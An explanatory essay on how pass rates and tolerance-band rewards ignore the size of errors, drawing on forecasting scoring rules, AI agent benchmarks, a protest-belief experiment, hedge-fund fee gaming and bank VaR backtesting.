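# How Heavy-Tailed Errors Distort Pass Rates and Threshold Rewards

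## What is a threshold score, and when is it a fair summary of error?

A threshold score depends only on whether an error or a result falls on the right side of a fixed limit. Exams with a pass mark and factory gauges that accept or reject parts both produce threshold scores. These scores are easy to compute and explain, and people use them to rank forecasters, approve medical devices, pay staff and train AI systems. But they discard the size of every error. This does little harm when errors follow a familiar shape such as the normal distribution's bell curve, because the share of errors beyond the limit then also determines how large those errors are. It can do great harm when a few errors are enormous or when outcomes fall into separate clusters.

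### Limits in weather, medicine, pay and AI

In its review of winter 2025–26, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, counted a temperature forecast as accurate if it came within 2°C of the observed temperature. By that measure, 96% of its one-day forecasts of maximum temperature were accurate, and 74% of its five-day forecasts. The range of 2°C either side of the observed temperature is a tolerance band, and the 96% is a pass rate, the share of cases that meet the threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration also uses a tolerance band for home blood glucose meters. It wants 95% of results within 15% of a comparison method, according to BioWorld's *FDA relaxes accuracy goals for POC blood glucose monitoring*. Other thresholds are a single limit, such as a sales bonus of €5,000 for anyone who sells €1 million in a year. Someone who sells €999,000 gets no bonus, the same as someone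 who sells €300,000.

Most AI benchmarks also work this way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, then ran several automatic checks on the company records. Each check returns 0 or 1, and an attempt's score is the product of its checks, so one failed check fails the attempt. An attempt that leaves the record unchanged scores 0, and so does one that alters a stranger's record. The same score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce rewarded behaviour more often. After training with this reward, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B improved from 51.70% to 60.78% on the benchmark.

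Because a model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, evaluators often run each task repeatedly. Two summaries are common. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 3 successes in 5 attempts, pass@2 comes to 0.9 and pass^2 to 0.3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used the first formula for programs that had to pass unit tests, and showed that the obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate p̂ into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, consistently gives too low a figure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, added pass^k for simulated customer service, where a customer gets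 one attempt and needs it to work. Both formulas treat the attempts as interchangeable, which is valid, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

These repeated-attempt scores show how consistently a model succeeds, which a single pass rate does not. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of its attempts at the tasks of Li and colleagues, and solved 47.53% of the tasks in all twenty attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all twenty times. So it practically always completes a large share of the tasks, and succeeds in about 36% of its attempts at the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, before the extra training, solved 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. But pass@k and pass^k are computed from the same 0-or-1 verdicts, so they measure how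 often and how regularly a model fails, not how much damage a failure does.

### Scoring functions and what they elicit

In forecasting, a scoring function turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. Under squared error, for example, a forecast of 20°C and an outcome of 23°C give a penalty of 9. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that any scoring function implicitly determines what a forecaster should report. To minimize her expected penalty, she should report the mean of her beliefs under squared error and the median under absolute error. A scoring function elicits a property of her beliefs when reporting that property gives the lowest expected penalty, so squared error elicits the mean.

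A ranking of forecasters can reverse when the scoring rule doesn't match the quantity they were asked to forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value was usually small and occasionally large. A "statistician" forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which in that simulation was less than half the mean. A tolerance band is also a scoring function, with a penalty of 0 inside the band and 1 outside. The best forecast under it is the centre of whichever band contains the most probability, which in general is neither the mean nor the median.

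### What the normal curve supplies

Suppose that errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the tolerance is δ. Dividing an error by σ gives a standard normal variable, so

P(|error| ≤ δ) = 2Φ(δ/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The right-hand side falls steadily as σ grows. Each pass rate therefore corresponds to exactly one σ, and since σ is the only unknown in the distribution, the pass rate fixes every other measure of error with it.

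The Met Office's 96% within 2°C, for instance, would imply a σ of 0.97°C. It would follow that the average error is about 0.8°C, that the forecasts which miss the band are off by 2.4°C on average, and that an error above 5°C happens about once in 3.5 million forecasts. The 74% at five days would imply a σ of 1.8°C. Only the pass rates here are measurements, and everything else comes out of the bell curve. (The Met Office itself assesses its forecasts in many other ways.)

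The assumption of mean zero matters too. With a tolerance of 10, an unbiased system with a σ of 5 has a pass rate of 95.4%, but so does a system that overshoots by about 8.3 on average with a σ of 1, and its typical error is twice as large. Errors far beyond the tolerance are still rare in both systems, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so quickly.

Without knowing the shape of the error distribution, we can infer very little about average error from a pass rate. If a share p of cases pass, the failures add at least (1 − p) × δ to the average error per case, since each of them exceeds δ, but there is no upper limit on what they add. A 97% pass rate is compatible with failures that all land just outside the band and with failures a million times larger.

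### Severity and the tail

Severity is how much harm one failure does, regardless of how often failures happen. A misplaced comma in a report and a deleted customer database may be equally frequent, but the second is far more severe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to average success rates, the dominant measure for AI agents, because they cannot separate harmless formatting errors from catastrophic actions such as deleting files. Its own safety score multiplies the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of a violation. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Expected loss is the average harm per case, with every failure counted at its severity. If 1 delivery in 100 is lost and each lost parcel costs €50,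 the expected loss is 50 cents per delivery.

How severe errors can get depends on the tail of their distribution, the part that describes very large values. A tail is light if it shrinks at least exponentially fast, as the normal distribution's does, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formally defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the tail probability P(X > x) multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. The difference shows up in sums. If two strangers have a very large combined height, both are probably tall, but if they have a very large combined fortune, one is probably rich and the other ordinary. Strictly, a quantity with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed, but the paper treats it as such if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its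 range. Whether language models' errors behave like that has to be measured, and the reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed.

The tail index α measures how heavy a tail is, with smaller values meaning heavier tails. Under a Pareto law, the standard heavy-tailed model, the probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α for x above a starting point m. Each doubling of x halves this probability when α = 1 and cuts it to an eighth when α = 3. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and so is the mean when α is 1 or less. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, instead uses ξ, which equals 1/α for a Pareto law. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, explains what the sign of ξ means: positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one, and negative for a tail with a finite upper limit.

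Multimodal distributions, which have two or more separate peaks, cause a different problem, because their average can fall where no outcomes occur. If a parcel arrives on Friday, or on Monday when it misses the van, its average arrival time falls at the weekend, when there are no deliveries.

Banks measure large losses with value at risk (VaR), a high quantile of loss. A portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of €10 million loses more than that on 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines expected shortfall, which other fields call CVaR or TVaR, as the average of all losses beyond the VaR. If the losses above €10 million average €25 million, the expected shortfall is €25 million. A pass rate is the probability of staying within a fixed limit, and VaR is the limit that corresponds to a fixed probability. If every loss beyond the limit were ten times larger, the pass rate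 and VaR would not change, but expected shortfall would grow tenfold. The same glossary describes backtesting, which compares each day's profit or loss with the VaR. The number of days that breached the VaR is another threshold score.

International capital rules have moved from value at risk (VaR) to expected shortfall, which banks must compute daily at the 97.5% level, according to the Bank for International Settlements. For normal losses with mean zero, the change hardly matters, because expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34σ and VaR at 99% is 2.33σ. For losses with a Pareto tail of index 1.1, expected shortfall at 97.5% is nearly five times VaR at 99%.

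### Two systems with a tolerance of 10

Suppose two systems estimate the same quantity, and an estimate passes if it is within 10 of the truth. System A has normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The limit is two standard deviations from the mean, so System A passes 2Φ(2) − 1 = 95.4% of cases. The average absolute error among its failures is σφ(2)/(1 − Φ(2)) = 5 × 0.0540/0.0228, or about 11.9, where φ is the standard normal density. Failures make up 4.55% of cases, so they add 0.54 to the average absolute error per case.

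System B passes 97% of cases. The sizes of its failures follow a Pareto law with minimum m = 10 and index α = 1.1. The mean of a Pareto law is αm/(α − 1), here 1.1 × 10/0.1 = 110, so the 3% of cases that fail contribute 0.03 × 110 = 3.3 to the mean error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95.4% | 97% |
| Average size of a failure | 11.9 | 110 |
| Failures' addition to average error per case | 0.54 | 3.3 |
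| Error exceeded in 1% of cases (99% VaR) | 12.9 | 27 |
| Average error in the worst 1% (expected shortfall) | 14.5 | 299 |

B has the higher pass rate, although its failures add six times as much error. Someone who saw only the 97% and assumed a bell curve would infer a σ of 4.6 and an average failure of 11.6, when the actual average is 110, more than nine times as large. Looking at a few of B's failures would not correct the mistake, since half of them are below 19. The average is so high because the largest 1% of failures, 3 cases in 10,000, account for about two-thirds of the total error from failures.

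The example doesn't specify how accurate B's passing estimates are. If they are as close as A's, which miss by 3.6 on average, then B's average error over all cases is 6.8, compared with 4.0 for A. B's average would be lower than A's only if its passing estimates missed by less than about 0.7 on average. B's failures would still add more error than A's if errors had an upper limit, as real errors arguably do. With every error capped at 1,000, B's failures average 47 and add 1.4 per case, more than twice what A's failures add.

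### When every failure costs the same

For some tasks, a threshold is the right score because all failures are equally bad. A key cut slightly wrong leaves the door shut, just as a badly cut one does. If every failure has the same loss c and every pass has zero loss, expected loss is c × (1 − pass rate), so ranking systems by pass rate gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss.

Pass rates can rank two systems correctly even when their failures are not equally harmful. If only failures count toward the loss, expected loss is the failure rate times the average severity of a failure. The system with the higher pass rate is therefore better unless the factor by which its failures are more severe exceeds the factor by which they are rarer. A fails about 1.5 times as often as B, so B's failures could average up to 18, against A's 11.9, before A became the better choice. A Pareto distribution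 starting at 10 has an average of 18 when its index is 2.25. With any lighter tail, ranking by pass rate would have picked the right system. It would also have done so at an index of 1.1 if the damage from an error stopped growing at any point below about 23.

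## What does a tolerance-band reward pay for when outcomes are skewed or have several peaks?

A pass rate computed afterwards only describes a forecaster's errors, but a bonus tied to it also changes her forecasts. It rewards her for reporting the number most likely to be within the tolerance of the true outcome. That number is also the average outcome if her beliefs are symmetric with a single peak, but it can be far from the average if they are skewed or have several peaks. The bonus gives her no reason to care how large her misses are.

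### The fullest interval

Suppose a forecaster reports x and wins a fixed bonus if the outcome Y lies within c of it. Her chance of winning is

P(x − c ≤ Y ≤ x + c) = F(x + c) − F(x − c)

where F(y) is the probability she gives to outcomes below y, for a quantity that varies continuously. The x that maximises this chance is the midpoint of what Gneiting calls the modal interval, the fullest interval of length 2c. It closes in on the mode, the likeliest single value, as c shrinks.

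If the forecaster's beliefs have a density f, moving the band from x − c to x + c slightly to the right gains probability at the rate f(x + c) at its right edge and loses it at the rate f(x − c) at its left edge. These rates are equal at the best report. The distribution of outcomes outside the band doesn't affect the best report unless another band of the same width contains more probability.

Expected squared error is lowest when the report is the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is the median. Both depend on more of the distribution than a tolerance-band reward does. For a report x and mean μ, expected squared error equals the variance plus (x − μ)², so every outcome influences the best report in proportion to its probability and its distance from that report. Under absolute error, an outcome influences the best report only through its probability and the side of the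 report on which it falls.

### A cost with two peaks

Suppose a repair costs 100 with probability 0.55 and 200 with probability 0.45, because some machines need a new part. An estimator earns a bonus for every estimate within 10 of the actual cost. Any estimate between 90 and 110 earns the bonus 55% of the time, and any estimate between 190 and 210 earns it 45% of the time. No other estimate ever earns it, including the mean, 145. The estimator therefore does best with an estimate in the lower range, such as 100, which is 100 too low in 45% of cases. A workshop that budgets 100 per repair will run short by 45 per repair on average.

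If the expensive repair costs 2,000 instead of 200, the mean rises to 955 and the workshop's average shortfall to 855, but 100 is still the best report and still wins 55% of the time. The best report under absolute error is also still 100, because that is the median. But the average penalty rises from 45 to 855, so anyone tracking it will notice a problem that the pass rate doesn't show.

A small change in belief can greatly change which report is best. Suppose a repair will cost either 100 or 200. If the probability of the expensive repair rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the mean moves only from 149 to 151, but the best report under a narrow band jumps from 100 to 200. The best report also depends partly on the tolerance chosen. With a tolerance of 50, an estimate of 150 always earns the reward, even though it is always wrong by 50.

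The table compares the best reports for several sets of beliefs. In the last two rows, the density is highest at zero and falls exponentially from there, as it often does for waiting times.

| Beliefs about the outcome | Best report, band of ±10 | Best report, absolute error (median) | Best report, squared error (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (55%) or 200 (45%) | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| 100 (55%) or 2,000 (45%) | 100 | 100 | 955 |
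| 100 (40%), 200 (30%) or 300 (30%) | 100 | 200 | 190 |
| Exponential with mean 100 | 10 | 69 | 100 |
| Exponential with mean 1,000 | 10 | 693 | 1,000 |

Squared error elicits the mean but, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out, it does not in general distinguish between beliefs that share a mean. Someone who is sure that every repair costs 145 and someone who knows about the two prices would submit the same estimate. That estimate may be enough for setting a budget, but it isn't enough for deciding how many spare parts to stock.

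### Skewed outcomes

The exponential rows show that the best report under a band reward can depend very little on what the forecaster believes. When the density is highest at zero and falls from there, the interval of width 2c with the most probability starts at zero, so the best report is its midpoint, c. With c = 10, a forecaster who expects a mean of 100 and one who expects a mean of 1,000 both do best by reporting 10. If the mean is 100, reporting 10 earns the reward 18% of the time, compared with 7% for reporting the mean.

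The same thing would happen in Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, where the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The asset's value is the square of a normal variable, so its density is also highest at zero and falls from there. Under a band of ±0.05, the pessimist's forecast would be the best possible forecast every day. On a day when the true mean is 1, it would earn the reward about 25% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the "statistician", who forecasts the true mean.

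Heavy tails don't change this. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 10 and a band of ±2, the best report is 12 whatever the tail index, even though the mean is 15 when the index is 3 and 110 when it is 1.1.

Some bands are proportional. Gneiting discusses a proposal from survival analysis to accept a predicted lifetime if the patient's actual lifetime is between half and twice the prediction. For example, a prediction of two months is right if the patient dies between one and four months. On a logarithmic scale this band has a fixed width, and the logarithm of the best prediction is the midpoint of the interval of that width most likely to contain the logarithm of the lifetime. Suppose a doctor believes that the logarithm of a patient's lifetime is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the median lifetime is 12 months. The doctor's best prediction is 12 months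 under this rule, close to the mode of 4.4 months under a band of a few days either side, and 19.8 months under squared error.

### The Hong Kong protest experiment

Canen and Chakraborty (2022) argued in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* that mistaking one of these answers for another can reverse a scientific conclusion. They first proved that if beliefs have a single peak, the best report under a band lies within c of the mode. Their reasoning is the sliding argument above, that as long as the whole band lies on one side of the peak, moving it towards the peak adds more probability than it removes.

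They then considered someone whose beliefs about the share of people joining a protest follow a skewed distribution, Beta(1.5, 4), with a mode of about 14% and a mean of about 27%. If she learns that the true share is 17%, her beliefs narrow around that value, which raises the mode and lowers the mean. Under a band reward, her reported belief goes up even though she now expects fewer protesters on average.

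Canen and Chakraborty applied this to a well-known field experiment. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) asked students at a Hong Kong university to guess what percentage of the study's participants planned to join the annual march of 1 July 2016. A guess within 2 percentage points earned HK$10. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students that the true figure was 17%. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high did the opposite. Cantoni and colleagues concluded that these students treated protest as a game of strategic substitutes, in which people stay at home if they expect others to go. Many recent models of protest assume instead that a larger expected crowd draws more people in.

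The objection is that the bonus rewarded students for reporting modes, while the decision to march plausibly depends on the mean. To show that this could matter, Canen and Chakraborty built a model in which students march if their mean belief about turnout exceeds 16.5%, so larger expected crowds draw people in. One group starts with a mode of 30% and a mean of 16.45%. The news moves both to 17%, so these students lower their reports from 30% to 17% but decide to march. Another group starts with a mode of 5% and a mean of 10%. The news raises their reports to 17% but their mean to only 12.7%, so they stay at home. A researcher who mistook the reports for means would conclude that high expectations discourage protest, although the model assumes the opposite.

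It is harder to tell how common such reversals were among the real students. Canen and Chakraborty fitted Beta distributions to the students' guesses, treating each guess as a mode, and drew 100,000 sets of beliefs from the fitted model. In 34.8% of them, the news would have moved the mean and the mode in opposite directions. They call the exercise illustrative and do not claim to refute the original result. Each student gave only one guess, which is not enough to determine how spread out or lopsided that student's beliefs were, so the 34.8% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

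The Beta model also explains only part of the experiment, because it allows reversals only among students who guessed too low, about 71% of the sample. The mean of a single-peaked Beta distribution always lies between its mode and 50%, so any student whose mode was above 17% also had a mean above 17%, and the news lowered both. But the students who guessed too high also behaved as if protest were a game of substitutes. A reversal could explain their behavior only if they held beliefs like those of the model's first group, with a most likely turnout of 30% and an average below 17%. Such beliefs are possible, for instance with a second peak near zero, but nobody has shown that the students held them.

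Cantoni and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that their bonus rewarded the mode, which equals the mean if beliefs are symmetric and single-peaked. They added that the mean and mode of the guesses were close to the true figure. Canen and Chakraborty replied that this describes how guesses vary between students, not the shape of any one student's beliefs. They propose paying B − A(x − r)² for a report r when the truth is x, with A and B fixed in advance, which makes the mean the most profitable answer.

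### Why no reward elicits the mode itself

A researcher who wants the mode might make the band very narrow. This moves the best report toward the mode, but it also shrinks the chance of getting the reward toward zero. When the outcome is continuous, the chance of matching it exactly is zero, so with no tolerance every report has an expected reward of zero and none is better than another.

A more sophisticated reward doesn't help either. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that the band score is essentially the only score that elicits the band's midpoint, apart from rescaling it or adding amounts that do not depend on the report. Means and quantiles, by contrast, each have a large family of suitable scores. No score elicits the mode of a continuous quantity. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) shows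 that this remains true even if all permitted beliefs have a smooth density with one peak.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler's proof starts from a distribution that is almost flat between two points a and b. Adding a tiny bump at some point x₁ makes x₁ the mode, and adding an equally tiny bump at x₂ instead makes x₂ the mode. A scoring function that elicits the mode must favour x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second. But the two distributions are nearly identical, so each report's expected score is nearly the same under both. As the bumps shrink to nothing, the expected scores of x₁ and x₂ over the flat stretch must become equal. The same holds for every stretch that contains both points, which implies that the two reports earn the same score for almost every outcome. Such a score cannot favour the mode over any other report.

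The result does not apply to discrete quantities, such as the number of goals in a match, where rewarding an exact hit elicits the mode.

Some quantities that no single score elicits, such as the variance, can be calculated from others. A forecaster can report the mean and the mean of the square, and subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the square gives the variance. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode cannot be calculated this way. However many means, quantiles or similar quantities a forecaster reports, two distributions can agree on all of them and still have different modes. The same is true of the midpoint of the fullest interval, even though a band reward elicits it directly.

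Eliciting a belief is also harder when it concerns something nobody will observe, such as a machine's underlying failure rate, because payment can depend only on the machine's record. *Elicitability* (2025) finds that eliciting the mode or median of such a belief takes as much data as eliciting the whole distribution, while a few observations are sometimes enough for the mean.

### Finding the fullest interval in data

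Even someone with plenty of data and no reason to misreport can have trouble finding the fullest interval. Dearborn and Frongillo repeated an earlier simulation with a mixture of two normal distributions. A narrow one centred on −2 holds a quarter of the probability, and a broad one centred on 2 holds the rest. The peak at −2 is only about 3% higher. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 values and looked for the fullest interval with a tolerance of 0.1. It lay closer to the correct peak in only 447 trials. With narrower bands, the count was between 424 and 433.

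The reason is that the two intervals hold almost the same probability, 4.08% around −2 and 3.99% around 2. A sample of 10,000 therefore has about 408 values in one and 399 in the other, and chance moves each count by about 20. The broad peak also has many positions nearly as good as its centre, and in most samples one of them has the highest count by chance. If one forecaster always says −2 and another always says 2, it would take nearly 400,000 cases for the difference in their pass rates to reach two standard errors. With a tolerance of 0.5, the forecaster who always says 2 does better, with a pass rate of 19.6% against 17.7%.

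The mean of this mixture, which is 1, is easier to estimate. The average of 10,000 draws usually falls within 0.05 of it. This advantage shrinks or disappears when tails are heavy, because a few extreme values can dominate the sample average.

### The case for paying by a band

The main argument for band rewards is that they are easy to understand. "You get HK$10 if you are within 2 points" needs less explanation than a quadratic formula usually does. Burdea and Woon (2022) concluded from online experiments that the quality of reported beliefs may depend more on how hard the task is to understand and how much effort people put in than on whether the reward formally favours honesty.

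Rewards that are better in theory can also do badly in practice. The binarized scoring rule pays a fixed prize with a probability that depends on the squared error, which in theory makes honest reporting optimal even for people who dislike risk. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested this rule on a probability that participants already knew. When the experimenters explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of the reports were wrong. This is evidence against one such rule, but it does not show that a band would have done better.

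In theory, a tolerance band has the advantage of giving cautious and adventurous forecasters the same incentive. It has only two possible payments, so both do best by maximising their chance of winning. When cash payments depend on squared error, the best report can vary with the forecaster's attitude to risk. In the repair example, an estimator who dislikes risk would move her report from 145 towards 150 to reduce her loss in the worse case.

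People may also report modes without any incentive. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) analysed nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked people what they expected to earn in four months. The answers were compatible with rational forecasts of the mode, but not of the mean or the median. The paper also cites a 1964 experiment in which people predicted modes and medians accurately when suitably paid, but had difficulty with means. If so, people can supply what a band reward pays for. An economist who averages such answers to predict total income may then get the total wrong, even if the answers are honest.

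The choice of reward often makes no difference. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by the economist Clive Granger: if beliefs are symmetric, continuous and single-peaked, their shared mean, median and mode is an optimal report under any score that depends only on the size of the error and is best at zero error. Symmetry without a single peak is not enough. If a repair costs 100 or 200 with equal probability, the best report under squared error is 150, but a band of ±10 gives no reward for that report.

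## When does a pass/fail reward pay for taking on a rare, large loss?

A bonus for meeting a target can change which risks people take as well as what they report. Someone whose average result falls short of the target can improve her chances of meeting it by accepting a small probability of a huge loss. She gains from this if somebody else bears most of the loss. The gamble need not lower her average result, and people can mistake it for skill for years.

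### Risk-taking around a target

Suppose an agent's results are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and she earns a reward for any result above t. Her chance of earning it is

1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and the target is 2, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of passing from 2.3% to 15.9%. With a mean of 4, the same change lowers it from 97.7% to 84.1%. An agent whose mean score is below the target therefore gains from more variance, and one whose mean is above it gains from less. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason.

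With normal results, an agent whose mean is below the target can never reach a 50% chance, because half of her results fall below the mean. A lopsided bet can do much better. If her result X is never below −L, then X + L is never negative, and Markov's inequality gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ (μ + L)/(t + L)

She reaches this ceiling with a bet that has only two outcomes, t and −L. With a mean of 0 and a target of 2, the ceiling is 50% if the worst loss is 2, 90% if it is 18 and 99% if it is 198. The larger the loss she can risk, the closer she gets to a certain reward. She would even accept a lower mean to make such a bet. If her mean fell from 0 to −1, a worst loss of 198 would still give her a 98.5% chance of the reward.

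### How to imitate a skilled fund manager

Fund managers can make bets of this kind with options. Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* how a manager with no skill can use options to imitate one who beats the market by 10% every year.

Assume safe investments earn nothing. The manager starts the year with $100 million of his investors' money. He sells options that pay out $110 million if an unlikely event happens, such as a very large rise in a share index. The event has a probability of 1 in 11, so he sells the options at their fair price of $10 million and now holds $110 million, enough to cover the payout. If the event doesn't happen, he keeps the $110 million and reports a return of 10%. If it does, he pays out everything and his investors lose all their money. The expected value of the fund is still 10/11 × 110 = $100 million.

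If the manager repeats the bet every year, he has a (10/11)^5, or about 62%, chance of meeting the 10% target five years in a row, and a 39% chance of meeting it for ten. With a 3% target, the chances are 86% and 74%. In general, the chance of imitating an excess return of a for T years is 1/(1 + a)^T. By Markov's inequality, no unskilled manager can do better without risking more than the fund holds. More frequent reports don't help investors, because he can split the yearly bet into daily ones with the same overall chance of survival.

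Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of returns above a benchmark. Foster and Young imagined a manager who raises $100 million, keeps it in Treasury bills yielding 4%, and sells options on an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. The manager can expect more than $19 million in fees over five years and has a 59% chance of closing the fund without a crash.

Their theorem shows that under any contract without penalties, an unskilled manager who imitates a skilled manager's record earns, on average, at least her fees multiplied by the chance that the imitation succeeds. For a record of 10% a year over five years, that is at least 62% of her fees, even though he adds nothing to his investors' wealth.

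Real versions would be harder to spot. Foster and Young cite an example from the economist Andrew Lo, in which a fund sells insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 share index over the next one to three months. They also cite a 2004 study in which Agarwal and Naik found that the returns of many equity funds resemble those from selling such insurance. Foster and Young note that this resemblance does not prove the managers did this on purpose.

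### Why postponement, clawbacks and penalties fall short

A manager can still profit from risking a crash even if investors delay his bonus to give the crash time to happen. Suppose they pay him a single bonus after ten years, equal to 20% of everything he earned above a benchmark that doubled over that time. If he takes on crash risk to imitate a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year, he has a 74% chance of a fee worth 13.8% of the original fund. Clawbacks, which make a manager repay earlier bonuses after a crash, have the same weakness, because he keeps the bonuses if no crash happens.

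Another remedy, making the fund manager invest in the fund himself, may not deter him from the bet. The bet is fair, so it doesn't change the expected value of his stake, and he can offset the stake's gains and losses with private trades.

Penalizing a crash does not deter the imitator without also deterring the skilled manager. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund must deposit $50 million for a year and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can earn 10% could have made $5 million by investing the deposit herself, so she takes the job only if the fee is above $5 million. The imitator receives the fee with probability 10/11 and loses the deposit with probability 1/11, so he comes out ahead on average if 10/11 of the fee exceeds 1/11 of the deposit, which also means a fee above $5 million. Changing the size of the deposit moves both minimum fees equally, so any fee that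 attracts her still attracts him.

This exact match depends on two assumptions. The first is that the imitator is risk-neutral. If he is averse to risk, he will want more than $5 million to gamble on losing $50 million. The skilled manager takes no risk in this model, so she will not want more. The second assumption is that she can earn 10% on her own money. If her method works only in a large fund, she will accept a lower fee, and investors can offer one that the imitator would refuse. Even so, Foster and Young (2010) concluded in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that unskilled managers can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones when contracts include postponed fees, clawbacks or penalties.

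All these schemes use only the fund's returns, and an investor who can also see its positions knows much more. In the first example, she would see a promise to pay $110 million with probability 1 in 11, which is a debt worth $10 million. Subtracting it shows that the fund has gained nothing. Foster and Young expected transparency to reduce the problem but not end it. A manager can build nearly the same bet from ordinary options, and it is very hard to design a risk measure that managers cannot evade with derivatives. Skilled managers also have a reason to keep their positions secret, since no patent protects a trading method.

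### Pay dates that depend on results

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, gave a more hopeful answer to a narrower question. They looked for a contract that gives a manager no reason to gamble once she has the job, whereas Foster and Young looked for one that unskilled managers would turn down.

In one model, investors judge a manager's skill from her returns and move their money accordingly, and she can secretly add a fair bet of any shape to her trades. In a simplified version, her best choice is to sell disaster insurance and add some noise to the premiums so that investors cannot recognise the trade.

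The temptation is greater for impatient managers, because the deception works only for a while, and for managers whose skill would still work in a larger fund, because a good reputation then brings in more profit. The model predicts that "fallen stars", who show early promise and then disappoint, are especially likely to gamble. A common safeguard is to charge performance fees only on profits above the fund's previous peak. In the model, this removes the temptation if investors don't move their money in response to results, but it generally fails if they do.

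Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that postpones pay to dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance. It works because she cannot improve her reputation forever by gambling, since her true skill eventually shows in her returns. The promised pay is always at least as good as what she could get elsewhere, so she has no reason to renegotiate. Makarov and Plantin see the contract as a theoretical basis for proposals to combine deferred bonuses with clawbacks in banking.

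The loss could take a long time to appear, though. Someone who imitates a 3% excess return by risking a rare, large loss has a 55% chance of going twenty years without one.

Makarov and Plantin cite two pieces of evidence that the problem is real. A 2012 study by Jiang and Kelly found that a significant number of hedge funds are exposed to tail risk, and the Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that its pay system had not effectively distinguished returns due to skill from returns due to cheap funding.

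### Counting breaches at banks

Large banks have been able to use VaR to set their capital for trading losses since 1998, and supervisors check the banks' models with a threshold score. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* describes the current international version. Supervisors count breaches of the bank's one-day 99% VaR over 250 trading days and place the bank in a green, amber or red zone. More than four breaches raise a multiplier used to calculate the bank's capital requirement.

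The table shows how often three banks would land in each zone. The first has an accurate model, and the second has one whose VaR covers only 97% of days. The third is an imaginary bank that only sells insurance against an event that happens on 0.4% of days, about once a year. It loses money on fewer than 1% of days, so its true 99% VaR is zero however large the payout is.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model | Model covering 97% of days | Disaster insurer |
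|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 99.6% |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% | Almost never |

The figures for the first two banks follow from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off reliably passes accurate models and fails inaccurate ones. A cut-off at five breaches, for example, would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days.

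The disaster insurer is in the green zone more often than the bank with ordinary risks and an accurate model, even if a single payout would bankrupt it. A bank whose losses exceeded its VaR by one euro on each of ten days would be in the red zone.

Supervisors can still consider the size of a breach. The Basel Committee's 2019 *Application guidance* described losses far beyond VaR as a greater concern than slight breaches, and allowed supervisors to weigh this when deciding whether a bank in the yellow zone should hold more capital. Its replacement omits that passage, but banks must still document and explain every breach, and supervisors may question a bank about any they consider significant. But four breaches of any size do not normally raise the multiplier.

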